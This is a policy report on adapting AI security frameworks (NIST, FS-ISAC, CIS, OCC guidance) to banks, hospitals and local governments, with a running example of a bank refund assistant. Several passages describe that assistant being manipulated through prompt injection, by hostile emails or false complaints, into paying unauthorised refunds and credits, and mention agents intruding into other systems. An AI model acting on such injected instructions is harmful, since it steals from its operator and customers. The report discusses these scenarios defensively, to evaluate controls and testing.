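The framework has no fixed evidence requirements. According to KPMG, its examples of evidence are illustrative, and firms should weigh the value of each piece against the cost of producing it. ZwillGen adds that copying the examples does not guarantee that a firm will satisfy an auditor or regulator.

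In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicts that examiners will ask where a control operates, who owns it, which system enforces it and what shows that it works. It also expects them to ask how a financial institution monitors changes in the model's behaviour and tests its dependence on suppliers. It considers a system log a better answer than a policy document.

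The bank could answer all of these questions about the $200 limit in a few minutes. The payment system enforces the limit, the operational risk manager reviews it, and the test results show the system rejecting a $201 refund. The bank monitors the hourly refund rate and reruns its tests when the supplier changes the model. A bank that had put the limit only in the assistant's instructions could produce a well-written policy, but no log of the payment system rejecting refunds over the limit.

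The prediction comes from lawyers who advise firms on such examinations, and examiners may turn out to be less strict. The questions are still useful, because a bank that can't answer them probably doesn't know whether its safeguard works.

### FS-ISAC's advice on threats

The FS AI RMF covers all of AI management, including fairness and consumer protection, while FS-ISAC concentrates more on threats. FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group began with six papers, each for particular departments of a firm. *Financial Services and AI* introduces them. Firms can adapt the advice to their size, needs and appetite for risk.

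FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) is the paper closest to the bank's problem. It covers threats including indirect prompt injection, excessive permissions, poisoning, data leaks and the compromise of an outside supplier. A long table at the end matches threats to weaknesses, controls and the relevant frameworks. The bank's engineers could look up "excessive permissions" there and compare the controls with their own wording for AC-6. Because the paper dates from 2024, they should also check newer guidance on agents. A companion document, *Responsible AI Principles*, states more briefly that firms must have controls against data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft.

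FS-ISAC can also react quickly. Its *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), an advisory issued on April 19, warned members that new AI models could find software flaws and combine them into working attacks, and that traditional approaches to managing vulnerabilities "no longer hold". FS-ISAC later added lessons from member firms that had access to the most advanced models, and marked the changes in purple.

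The update recommends reconsidering priorities continuously, because attackers need less and less time to exploit a flaw. If the bank ranks its unpatched flaws at a monthly meeting, a flaw announced the day after could wait 30 days for a decision. The bank could instead let the engineer on duty move any flaw in an internet-facing system to the top of the list.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has given advice on agents' payments. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the board wants firms to consider human or dual approval for agents' transactions above certain thresholds. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and keeping audit trails. The bank's $200 threshold fits this advice well, and its refund tool restricts access by checking every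 request before any money moves.

The board also suggests that firms may need to treat agents as "synthetic employees" in their staff controls. This helps with access rights, since banks already know how to issue accounts, review their permissions and close them. But the comparison is misleading for accountability, because a bank can't discipline an agent for a wrong refund, and a named person still has to answer for it.

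### Health care and patient safety

In health care, Health-ISAC exchanges warnings, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council develops guidance with government. In November 2025 the council previewed AI security guidance in five parts, covering education, cyber defence, governance, the secure design of medical devices, and suppliers. It planned to publish the guidance in 2026.

A hospital cannot simply use the bank's version of the guidance, because it usually can't change the software in medical devices such as infusion pumps and scanners. The manufacturer controls that software and has to show regulators that changes are safe, whereas the bank controls its refund tool and can quickly add a rule. The hospital therefore makes its main decisions before the purchase, when it can still ask how the manufacturer will update the model and how the device works if the AI fails.

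A hospital can use the one-way connection that CISA recommends for industrial plants, so that a scanner sends images to the AI system but receives nothing back. Doctors would have to read the results on a separate screen, which takes longer.

Risk ratings also have to change. Multiplying impact by likelihood works reasonably well for refunds because losses and savings are both in dollars. A hospital, however, might have one model that drafts letters and is wrong once a week, and another that suggests drug doses and is wrong once in five years. The dosing model makes far fewer errors, but one wrong dose could kill someone. A health version of the guidance should therefore limit how bad the worst outcome can be, as well as the average loss, and require a clinician to confirm any step that could exceed the worst-outcome limit.

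### State and local government

States, cities and counties get much of their advice from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC. CIS publishes its own list of safeguards, the CIS Controls, and has extended it to AI instead of writing a new framework. Together with the security companies Astrix and Cequence, it released three companion guides in April 2026, according to an announcement carried by Zawya:

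- one on language models covers prompts, the text that a model receives and leaks of sensitive information;
- one on agents covers safe use of tools, limits on autonomy and access to other systems;
- one on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, covers access to tools, the accounts and keys that software uses, and records of what happened.

The guides are for organisations of every kind, including the bank. A county that already follows the CIS Controls gains more from them, because its staff can add the AI advice to a list they know. If the county has an assistant that answers property tax questions and can change a mailing address, the agent guide would be the best place to start, because a thief could redirect a tax refund with only the permission to change an address.

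On September 3 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced its newest project, a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC in which state and local bodies will use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. The participants will vary in size, region and experience. The pilot tests AI as a tool for security staff, so it falls under Defend rather than Secure in the Cyber AI Profile and won't show the county how to protect its tax assistant.

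CIS has promised implementation guidance, lessons learned and recommendations from the pilot. Their value will depend on whether CIS reports failures as well as successes, because OpenAI is helping to run a trial of its own product. Counties will want to know how many of the tool's findings were false and how many hours staff spent checking them. If the tool reports 200 weaknesses and each takes half an hour to check, staff will spend 100 hours on checks before they fix anything. CIS could test whether the tool helps by comparing the participants with similar counties that use ordinary scanning tools.

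### The sectors compared

| Sector and author | Starting point | Output | Audience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: Cyber Risk Institute and the oversight group | NIST AI RMF | 230 control objectives with sample evidence | Financial firms of any size and their suppliers | Free |
| Finance: FS-ISAC | NIST's attack classes and other frameworks | Papers for each department, and urgent advisories | Specialists in financial firms | Public papers are free; members pay dues |
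| Health care: Health Sector Coordinating Council | Federal guidance on AI and medical devices | Guidance in five parts, previewed in 2025 | Hospitals, device makers and other health organisations | Free |
| Government and others: CIS, Astrix and Cequence | CIS Controls | Three companion guides | Organisations in any sector | Free |
| State and local government: CIS, MS-ISAC and OpenAI | CIS Controls | A pilot, with guidance to follow | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | No price announced |

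Of the sectors covered here, only finance has a finished, objective-by-objective version of a NIST framework. This is partly because banks have the money and already employ people to match controls to evidence. FS-ISAC's members helped write more than 20 public papers in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*, whereas a county with one security employee can't lend that person to a working group for a year.

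### Do the extra details help?

The adapted guidance mainly helps a bank by giving it specific tasks to start with. An engineer who reads Govern 1.1 might not know what to do first, but can start work from a sample control and four examples of evidence. The shared numbering also lets a bank ask ten suppliers about GV-6.1.1 and compare the answers.

But the details don't always address the problem that security specialists care about most. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio told American Banker that the Treasury had to prioritise data poisoning and prompt injection, and called for automatic circuit breakers that disconnect misbehaving agents. American Banker judged that the framework meets this demand because it has an objective on shutting down systems that perform inconsistently. However, a shutdown only limits the damage after the attack is noticed. It doesn't prevent prompt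 injection, and fraudulent refunds may look consistent until the money has gone.

The most obvious drawback is duplicated work. The limit on the assistant's payment account now falls under the FS AI RMF, PR.AA-05 in the CSF, AC-3 or AC-6 in SP 800-53, excessive permissions in FS-ISAC's paper and safe tool use in the CIS agent guide. If five people each collect evidence for one list, the payment engineer will answer the same question five times. The bank can avoid this by keeping one record for each safeguard, with its owner, latest test and all the matching codes, and using it to answer auditors' questions about any of the lists.

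ZwillGen thinks the FS AI RMF could reduce duplication by giving separate departments a common language for controls. This seems plausible for a large bank, where the model risk, cybersecurity and purchasing teams each have their own list of controls. In a small bank where the same few people handle all three areas, there is less duplication to remove, and the framework mostly adds work.

Large members have also strongly influenced the finance resources. PNC, one of the largest American banks, co-wrote the paper on data labels, and its Deborah Guild chairs the FSSCC. Its chief executive, William Demchak, held an executive role in the oversight group, according to MeriTalk. Probably only big banks could spare the staff, and their experience with AI is valuable, but they may take for granted things that smaller banks lack. KPMG's plan for adopting the framework starts with a working group from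 technology, risk, compliance, legal, the business departments and senior management.

Some contributors to the guidance also sell related products or services. KPMG worked on the framework and now offers to assess firms against it, inviting customers to work with its "authors". Astrix sells security for the accounts and keys that AI agents use, a main subject of the guides it wrote with CIS. The advice can still be right, and federal agencies also recommend separate identities for agents. Before buying a product, an organisation should check whether the guide explains how to meet each recommendation with tools it already owns, as the bank did when it restricted its assistant's payment account.

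The scaling works least well for small firms. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd told American Banker that a significant gap in AI governance is whether small and midsize firms can reasonably manage risks from suppliers. The framework has a section on suppliers, and Lowenstein Sandler mentions a quick start guide for firms new to AI. But the framework's stages depend on how a firm uses AI, not on its headcount, so a credit union with 40 employees and one customer-facing agent could be placed in the same stage as a national bank.

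A small firm with one risky system would need most of a working year to meet the 193 objectives for the Evolving stage, if one employee spent a day on each. It would do better to choose the objectives that limit its losses, carry those out properly and record why it has postponed the rest. The framework allows this, since ZwillGen expects firms to tailor their controls and document the reasons. A short list of objectives for such firms, published by the Cyber Risk Institute, would make the choice easier, and more firms will need one as suppliers sell ready-made agents.

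KPMG says the framework's 230 objectives do not cover every AI risk or control. A bank could meet all of them and still miss a way to hijack its AI assistant, so it also needs to map attack paths and test the assistant.

### How experience returns to NIST and MITRE

Sector groups send some of what they learn back to the bodies whose documents they adapted. NIST took part in work on the financial framework, so its staff could see where banks found the AI RMF too general. They can use this in the current revision and the planned critical infrastructure profile. MITRE hears from firms through its Secure AI project and incident-sharing service. The Cyber Risk Institute also comments on international drafts, and in its *Response to Consultation* it urged the Financial Stability Board to say more about how advanced AI shortens the time firms have to fix weaknesses.

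The revision of the AI RMF is awkward for finance because the institute's codes copy NIST's. If NIST renumbers its subcategories, the matching financial objectives will need new codes, and the policies and contracts that cite them will need updating. GV-3.2.1, on human supervision of AI, is particularly likely to be affected because it belongs to Govern 3, the category on diversity. Banks therefore have a practical reason to want NIST to keep the framework's structure.

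Most of this feedback is opinion about drafts. Results from firms that have used the guidance would be more helpful. After using the FS AI RMF for a year, for example, the bank could tell the institute how many of the framework's 193 objectives led to changes, how many hours each objective took and which ones would have stopped the overdraft refunds. If 50 banks did the same, the institute could drop objectives that produce only paperwork, and NIST would learn which of its subcategories need more detail.

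## Requirements, uptake and evidence of effect

The bank could ignore the Cyber AI Profile, ATLAS and the financial AI RMF without breaking any law. The guidance becomes harder to ignore when an agency order, customer contract or state statute affecting the bank or its suppliers includes it.

### Orders to federal agencies

Federal agencies have the least choice about following guidance. CISA's directive of June 10, 2026 requires them to assess software flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. If a flaw meets at least three of these four criteria, agencies must fix it within three days, while past deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). If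 it meets all four, they must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA shortened the deadlines largely because new AI models could help attackers find and exploit flaws faster. Agencies have until December 7 to start meeting them.

CISA thinks agencies can meet the deadlines. At one agency it studied, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and about 60% could wait for the next system update. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that all of the more than one hundred agencies can work that fast.

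A binding order may also lack a penalty for missed deadlines. CISA's 2021 directive had none, although it required agencies to report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA can still set short deadlines in an emergency. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on October 27, reported a deadline only two days away.

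The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also sets rules for agencies. In 2022 it told them to collect statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices, which made NIST's advice a condition of sale. In January 2026 it rescinded that policy because the policy "prioritized compliance over security" (Edwards, 2026, *OMB Memo Calls for Risk-Based Approach to Software Security*). Agencies may still ask for the statements, but they no longer have to.

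### Contracts, cloud services and insurance

Orders to agencies soon affect their suppliers. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that its new rules on detecting, fixing and reporting vulnerabilities would become mandatory by December 7 to match. If the bank's document store runs on a cloud service that agencies also use, the bank may get faster fixes without asking. The bank would need to check, because some providers run a separate version for government.

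In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the law firm Wiley says it expects officials to write the directive's requirements into future contracts. It considers the deadlines almost unrealistic and warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule that everyone should follow. If a bank copies "three days" into its own policy and then takes ten, an auditor or opposing lawyer can easily fault it for breaking that policy.

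Private customers can create the same kind of duty if the contract wording is specific. A supplier's promise to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model is much easier to enforce than a promise to "follow the AI RMF", because the customer can check whether the notice arrived.

Insurers could demand safeguards too, but the bank first has to know what its policy covers. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. There can have been few such lawsuits in 2021, so the percentage is less informative than it looks. Standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. The bank should ask its insurer whether the policy covers a refund that the bank's own payment system approved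 after a stranger deceived the assistant, because a policy against computer break-ins might not.

### What bank examiners will ask

Bank examiners can inspect a bank's internal workings, which customers and insurers usually can't. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, left generative AI and agents out of its new guidance on model risk. On November 4 it covered them in a framework for its examiners. The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

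The OCC's AI supervisory framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) advises banks to pay close attention to it, since examiners may look harder at uses such as payment agents. Examiners will judge an AI system mainly by what it can do and whether its actions can be undone. A simple program that can move money may worry them more than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

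Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the OCC's four illustrative risk tiers. An "autonomous payment agent" is an example of the top tier, and an agent that starts conversations with customers belongs in the second. The bank's assistant pays refunds without approval, which suggests the top tier. But that tier is also for high-impact actions that are hard to reverse, and a $200 refund is neither high-impact nor hard to reverse. The bank would do well to prepare for the top tier anyway.

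Examiners may still have little power to make the bank fix a weakness. Their main tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. Since November 2, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have issued one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that creates a material financial risk. The bank can lose at most $2,000 a day through the assistant's refunds, which would not threaten even a small bank. An examiner who found the assistant open to prompt injection could therefore raise a concern but might not be able to require a fix. The examiner would have a stronger case if the assistant gave one customer's details to another, because the leak could break privacy law.

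State-chartered banks have other supervisors, and Crowell & Moring note that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own AI framework in September. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that regulators may also come to use NIST's Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. This is a consultancy's forecast, and the profile is still a draft.

### State laws that reward a framework

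Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's advice. Under section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation through "an internal review process" and "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk also counts, so the AI RMF itself should qualify.

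To escape liability, a company must therefore have found the problem itself and be following the framework, not just have a framework document. The words "most recent version" mean that a company's duties change whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Without the defence, a company that does not correct a violation within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. But the law would rarely help the bank with security, because it mainly bans building or using AI to cause certain harms on purpose, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. A bank whose assistant is manipulated by a hostile email has probably not broken the law, so it would not need the defence.

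Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law, so its effect depends on who holds that office. Nearly five months after the law took effect, the state's complaints website was still not running, according to Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026). Texas has since elected an attorney general and a governor who promised more regulation of industry, as Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports. However, a federal executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update*.

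Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defence to companies that followed a framework such as the AI RMF and also found and fixed their violations. The state repealed that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) confirms that the replacement has no such defence. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, though a federal court order temporarily bars the attorney general from enforcing it. The repeal removes the reason to follow the AI RMF for companies that wanted only legal protection in Colorado, but not for those that use it to find weaknesses.

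### What an assessor should accept as proof

A bank's AI assistant can pass a document review and still be vulnerable to theft. Suppose an assessor visits in November. The access policy limits the assistant to refunding fees, the inventory entry names an owner, and a test report from June shows the payment system rejecting a refund of $201. All three documents were accurate in June. In September, an engineer gave the assistant a second tool, which pays goodwill credits to unhappy customers, but did not add the fee check. The daily cap counts only refunds, so a thief who persuades the assistant with false complaints can keep collecting credits.

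The assessor would catch this by starting from the payments. If one in ten of the assistant's payments is a goodwill credit, a random sample of 25 will include at least one about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9^25). The assessor can then ask which document permits it. The OCC's framework supports this approach, because examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a failure even if the result looks reasonable. Crowell & Moring advise banks to consider whether they can compare logs of what a system did with what it was allowed to do.

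| Document in the file | How it can mislead | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access policy | Someone has added a tool since | Today's list of permissions, taken from the payment system and compared with the log |
| Records of human approval | Employees approve everything unread | Time spent on each request, the number refused, and the result of planted bad requests |
| Test report | The supplier has changed the model | The model version on the day of the test and now, and a fresh sample of attacks |
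| Supplier's questionnaire | Nobody checked the answers | The last notice of a change, and what the bank did about it |
| Incident plan | Nobody has tried it | The time an engineer took to disable the account in a drill |

National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that a human reviewer needs the information, skill and authority to refuse, and that clicking a button to approve may not count as oversight. The assessor could test reviewers by adding ten improper requests to the approval queue. A reviewer who notices only half of such requests has about a one in a thousand chance of catching all ten.

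Good evidence also goes out of date. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour can change with a model update, a new prompt or a change made by a supplier. The assessor should put a date and a model version on every conclusion, and the bank should say which changes would invalidate it.

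### Claimed use and actual practice

Companies can easily claim to use a framework, so a reader needs to know the number of replies, the exact question and the sponsor before giving any weight to a survey figure on adoption. For example, if a security vendor surveys 10,000 firms, 400 reply and 240 of them tick "we use the AI RMF", the vendor can announce that 60% of firms use it. But those 240 are only 2.4% of the firms surveyed, and firms that care about the subject were probably the most likely to reply. A tick could also mean anything from reading a summary to testing every safeguard.

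The Cyber AI Profile drew many comments, and many institutions helped with the financial AI RMF. This participation shows interest and some influence over the text, but it does not measure use, because a bank can comment on a draft without applying the final version.

Surveys can make security practice look much better than measurements do, because an organisation can truthfully say it "uses" guidance that it only partly follows. CISA publishes a free list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and urges everyone to use it. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon reported by CyberScoop. The median time to a complete fix rose to 43 days.

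Organisations do not always adopt a security practice, even when they are legally required to. After the SolarWinds breach, OMB ordered agencies in 2021 to keep detailed security logs. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than a dozen had not met even the most basic requirements. GAO's recommendations appear to remain open, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*. OMB has since replaced the order, partly because storing so much data was expensive, and now wants agencies to log the most useful events first.

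Both examples concern ordinary cybersecurity. They are a reason to doubt unverified claims about AI frameworks, but they don't show how many banks have put those frameworks into practice.

### Does following the guidance reduce incidents?

Comparing reported attacks at organisations that follow the guidance with those at organisations that don't could easily mislead, because those that follow it may notice more of the attacks they suffer. For example, a group of banks that follows the guidance might suffer 10 successful attacks, notice 80% of them and report eight, while a group that doesn't might suffer 20, notice 30% and report six. The first group would appear less secure even though the guidance had halved the number of successful attacks.

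Other differences between adopters and non-adopters can make the guidance look more effective than it is. Large banks are more likely to adopt a framework, but they also have more engineers, better software and regular examinations. If they lose less money to fraud, the reason may be their engineers rather than the framework. Criminals may also attack large banks more often, which would make the guidance look less effective. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size, but they can hardly adjust for how seriously its managers take security.

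Serious incidents are also rare, which makes an effect hard to detect. If 2% of banks had one each year and the guidance cut this to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 banks that follow the guidance and 2,300 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups combined would include roughly as many banks as there are in the United States.

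A smaller study could measure resistance to attack instead. The Cyber Risk Institute, for example, could recruit 60 banks, choose 30 at random to get help with the financial AI RMF this year, and help the rest next year. Outside testers would then send the same hostile emails to a test copy of each bank's assistant. Thirty banks in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 25% in the share of assistants that paid an improper refund. The study would not count real thefts, but random assignment would keep differences in the banks' wealth from biasing the comparison.

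Audits of older rules offer only indirect support. The GAO concluded in 2020 that DHS's binding directives had strengthened federal cybersecurity, though they needed improvement. This suggests that clear orders with deadlines can help, but a voluntary list of outcomes may not have the same effect. Breaches still occur. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network recently took some systems offline after an intrusion, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Such breaches don't prove that the directives are useless, because nobody can count the intrusions they prevented.

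The evidence is better for some individual safeguards, because an engineer can observe their effects directly. The bank can see without a national study that the refund limit in its payment system reduces its losses. It is much harder to tell whether the other 192 objectives that the financial framework sets for a bank at the Evolving stage provide any further benefit.

### CISA's weaker position

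Guidance also needs publishers who can keep it current and help people use it. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, including work with critical infrastructure companies. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force did not include CISA, which coordinates critical infrastructure security.

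Geller (2026) pointed out the omission the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group four weeks later. Experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may still contribute through its parent department, DHS, since Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force is due to work with DHS.

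CISA is still working on AI. It wrote the October practices on agent incidents with NIST and NSA after the task force began. But it has lost staff. Influence over policy also matters to CISA because it relies mostly on persuasion. An infrastructure company deciding whom to call about an AI attack may prefer an agency that the White House consults.

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The new sector would include model developers, data centres and chips. CISA already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports the group's argument that so many industries depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several industries.

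Designation would give AI companies services such as threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free. That could indirectly benefit the bank by protecting its model supplier. But Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects a bureaucratic fight over who leads, and notes that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status. CISA would also need enough staff to carry out its added responsibilities.

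### Voluntary guidance or mandatory rules?

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to how fast AI changes. If Congress had turned the AI RMF into law in January 2023, banks would now be complying with a list of common security concerns that omits prompt injection. NIST is slow to revise its documents, but it can still do so faster than Congress can amend a statute. Rules also encourage companies to produce whatever will satisfy an inspector, as OMB complained about the supplier statements. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports President Trump's broader argument that new restrictions could hold back American technology.

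The administration relies on promises instead. In late September the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord, which Trump called "morally binding", that commits them to internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. A moral obligation may influence six famous companies under public scrutiny, but is less likely to influence a small vendor that sells banks AI agents that handle refunds.

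Critics want enforceable requirements. After Trump named the leaders of the White House task force, Senator Mark Warner said the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards "without offering a serious alternative", according to MeriTalk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for developers of the most powerful models. Even the task force will examine whether AI laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times. Its report is due 120 days after it began work.

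The better argument for rules is that voluntary guidance is weakest where the harm from a failed safeguard falls mainly on others. The bank loses its own money on a wrongful refund, so it has good reason to limit refunds without any law. It has less reason to prevent a leak of customers' details, or to tell another company promptly that the bank's agent has broken into that company's systems.

Lawmakers could therefore require a few measures that protect outsiders and that an inspector can check, such as prompt notice to victims, logs kept for at least six months and a tested way to switch an agent off. They could leave the choice of filters, models and approval steps to guidance that NIST can revise. The GAO's findings on logging suggest that these requirements would also need inspections and a penalty for organisations that don't comply.
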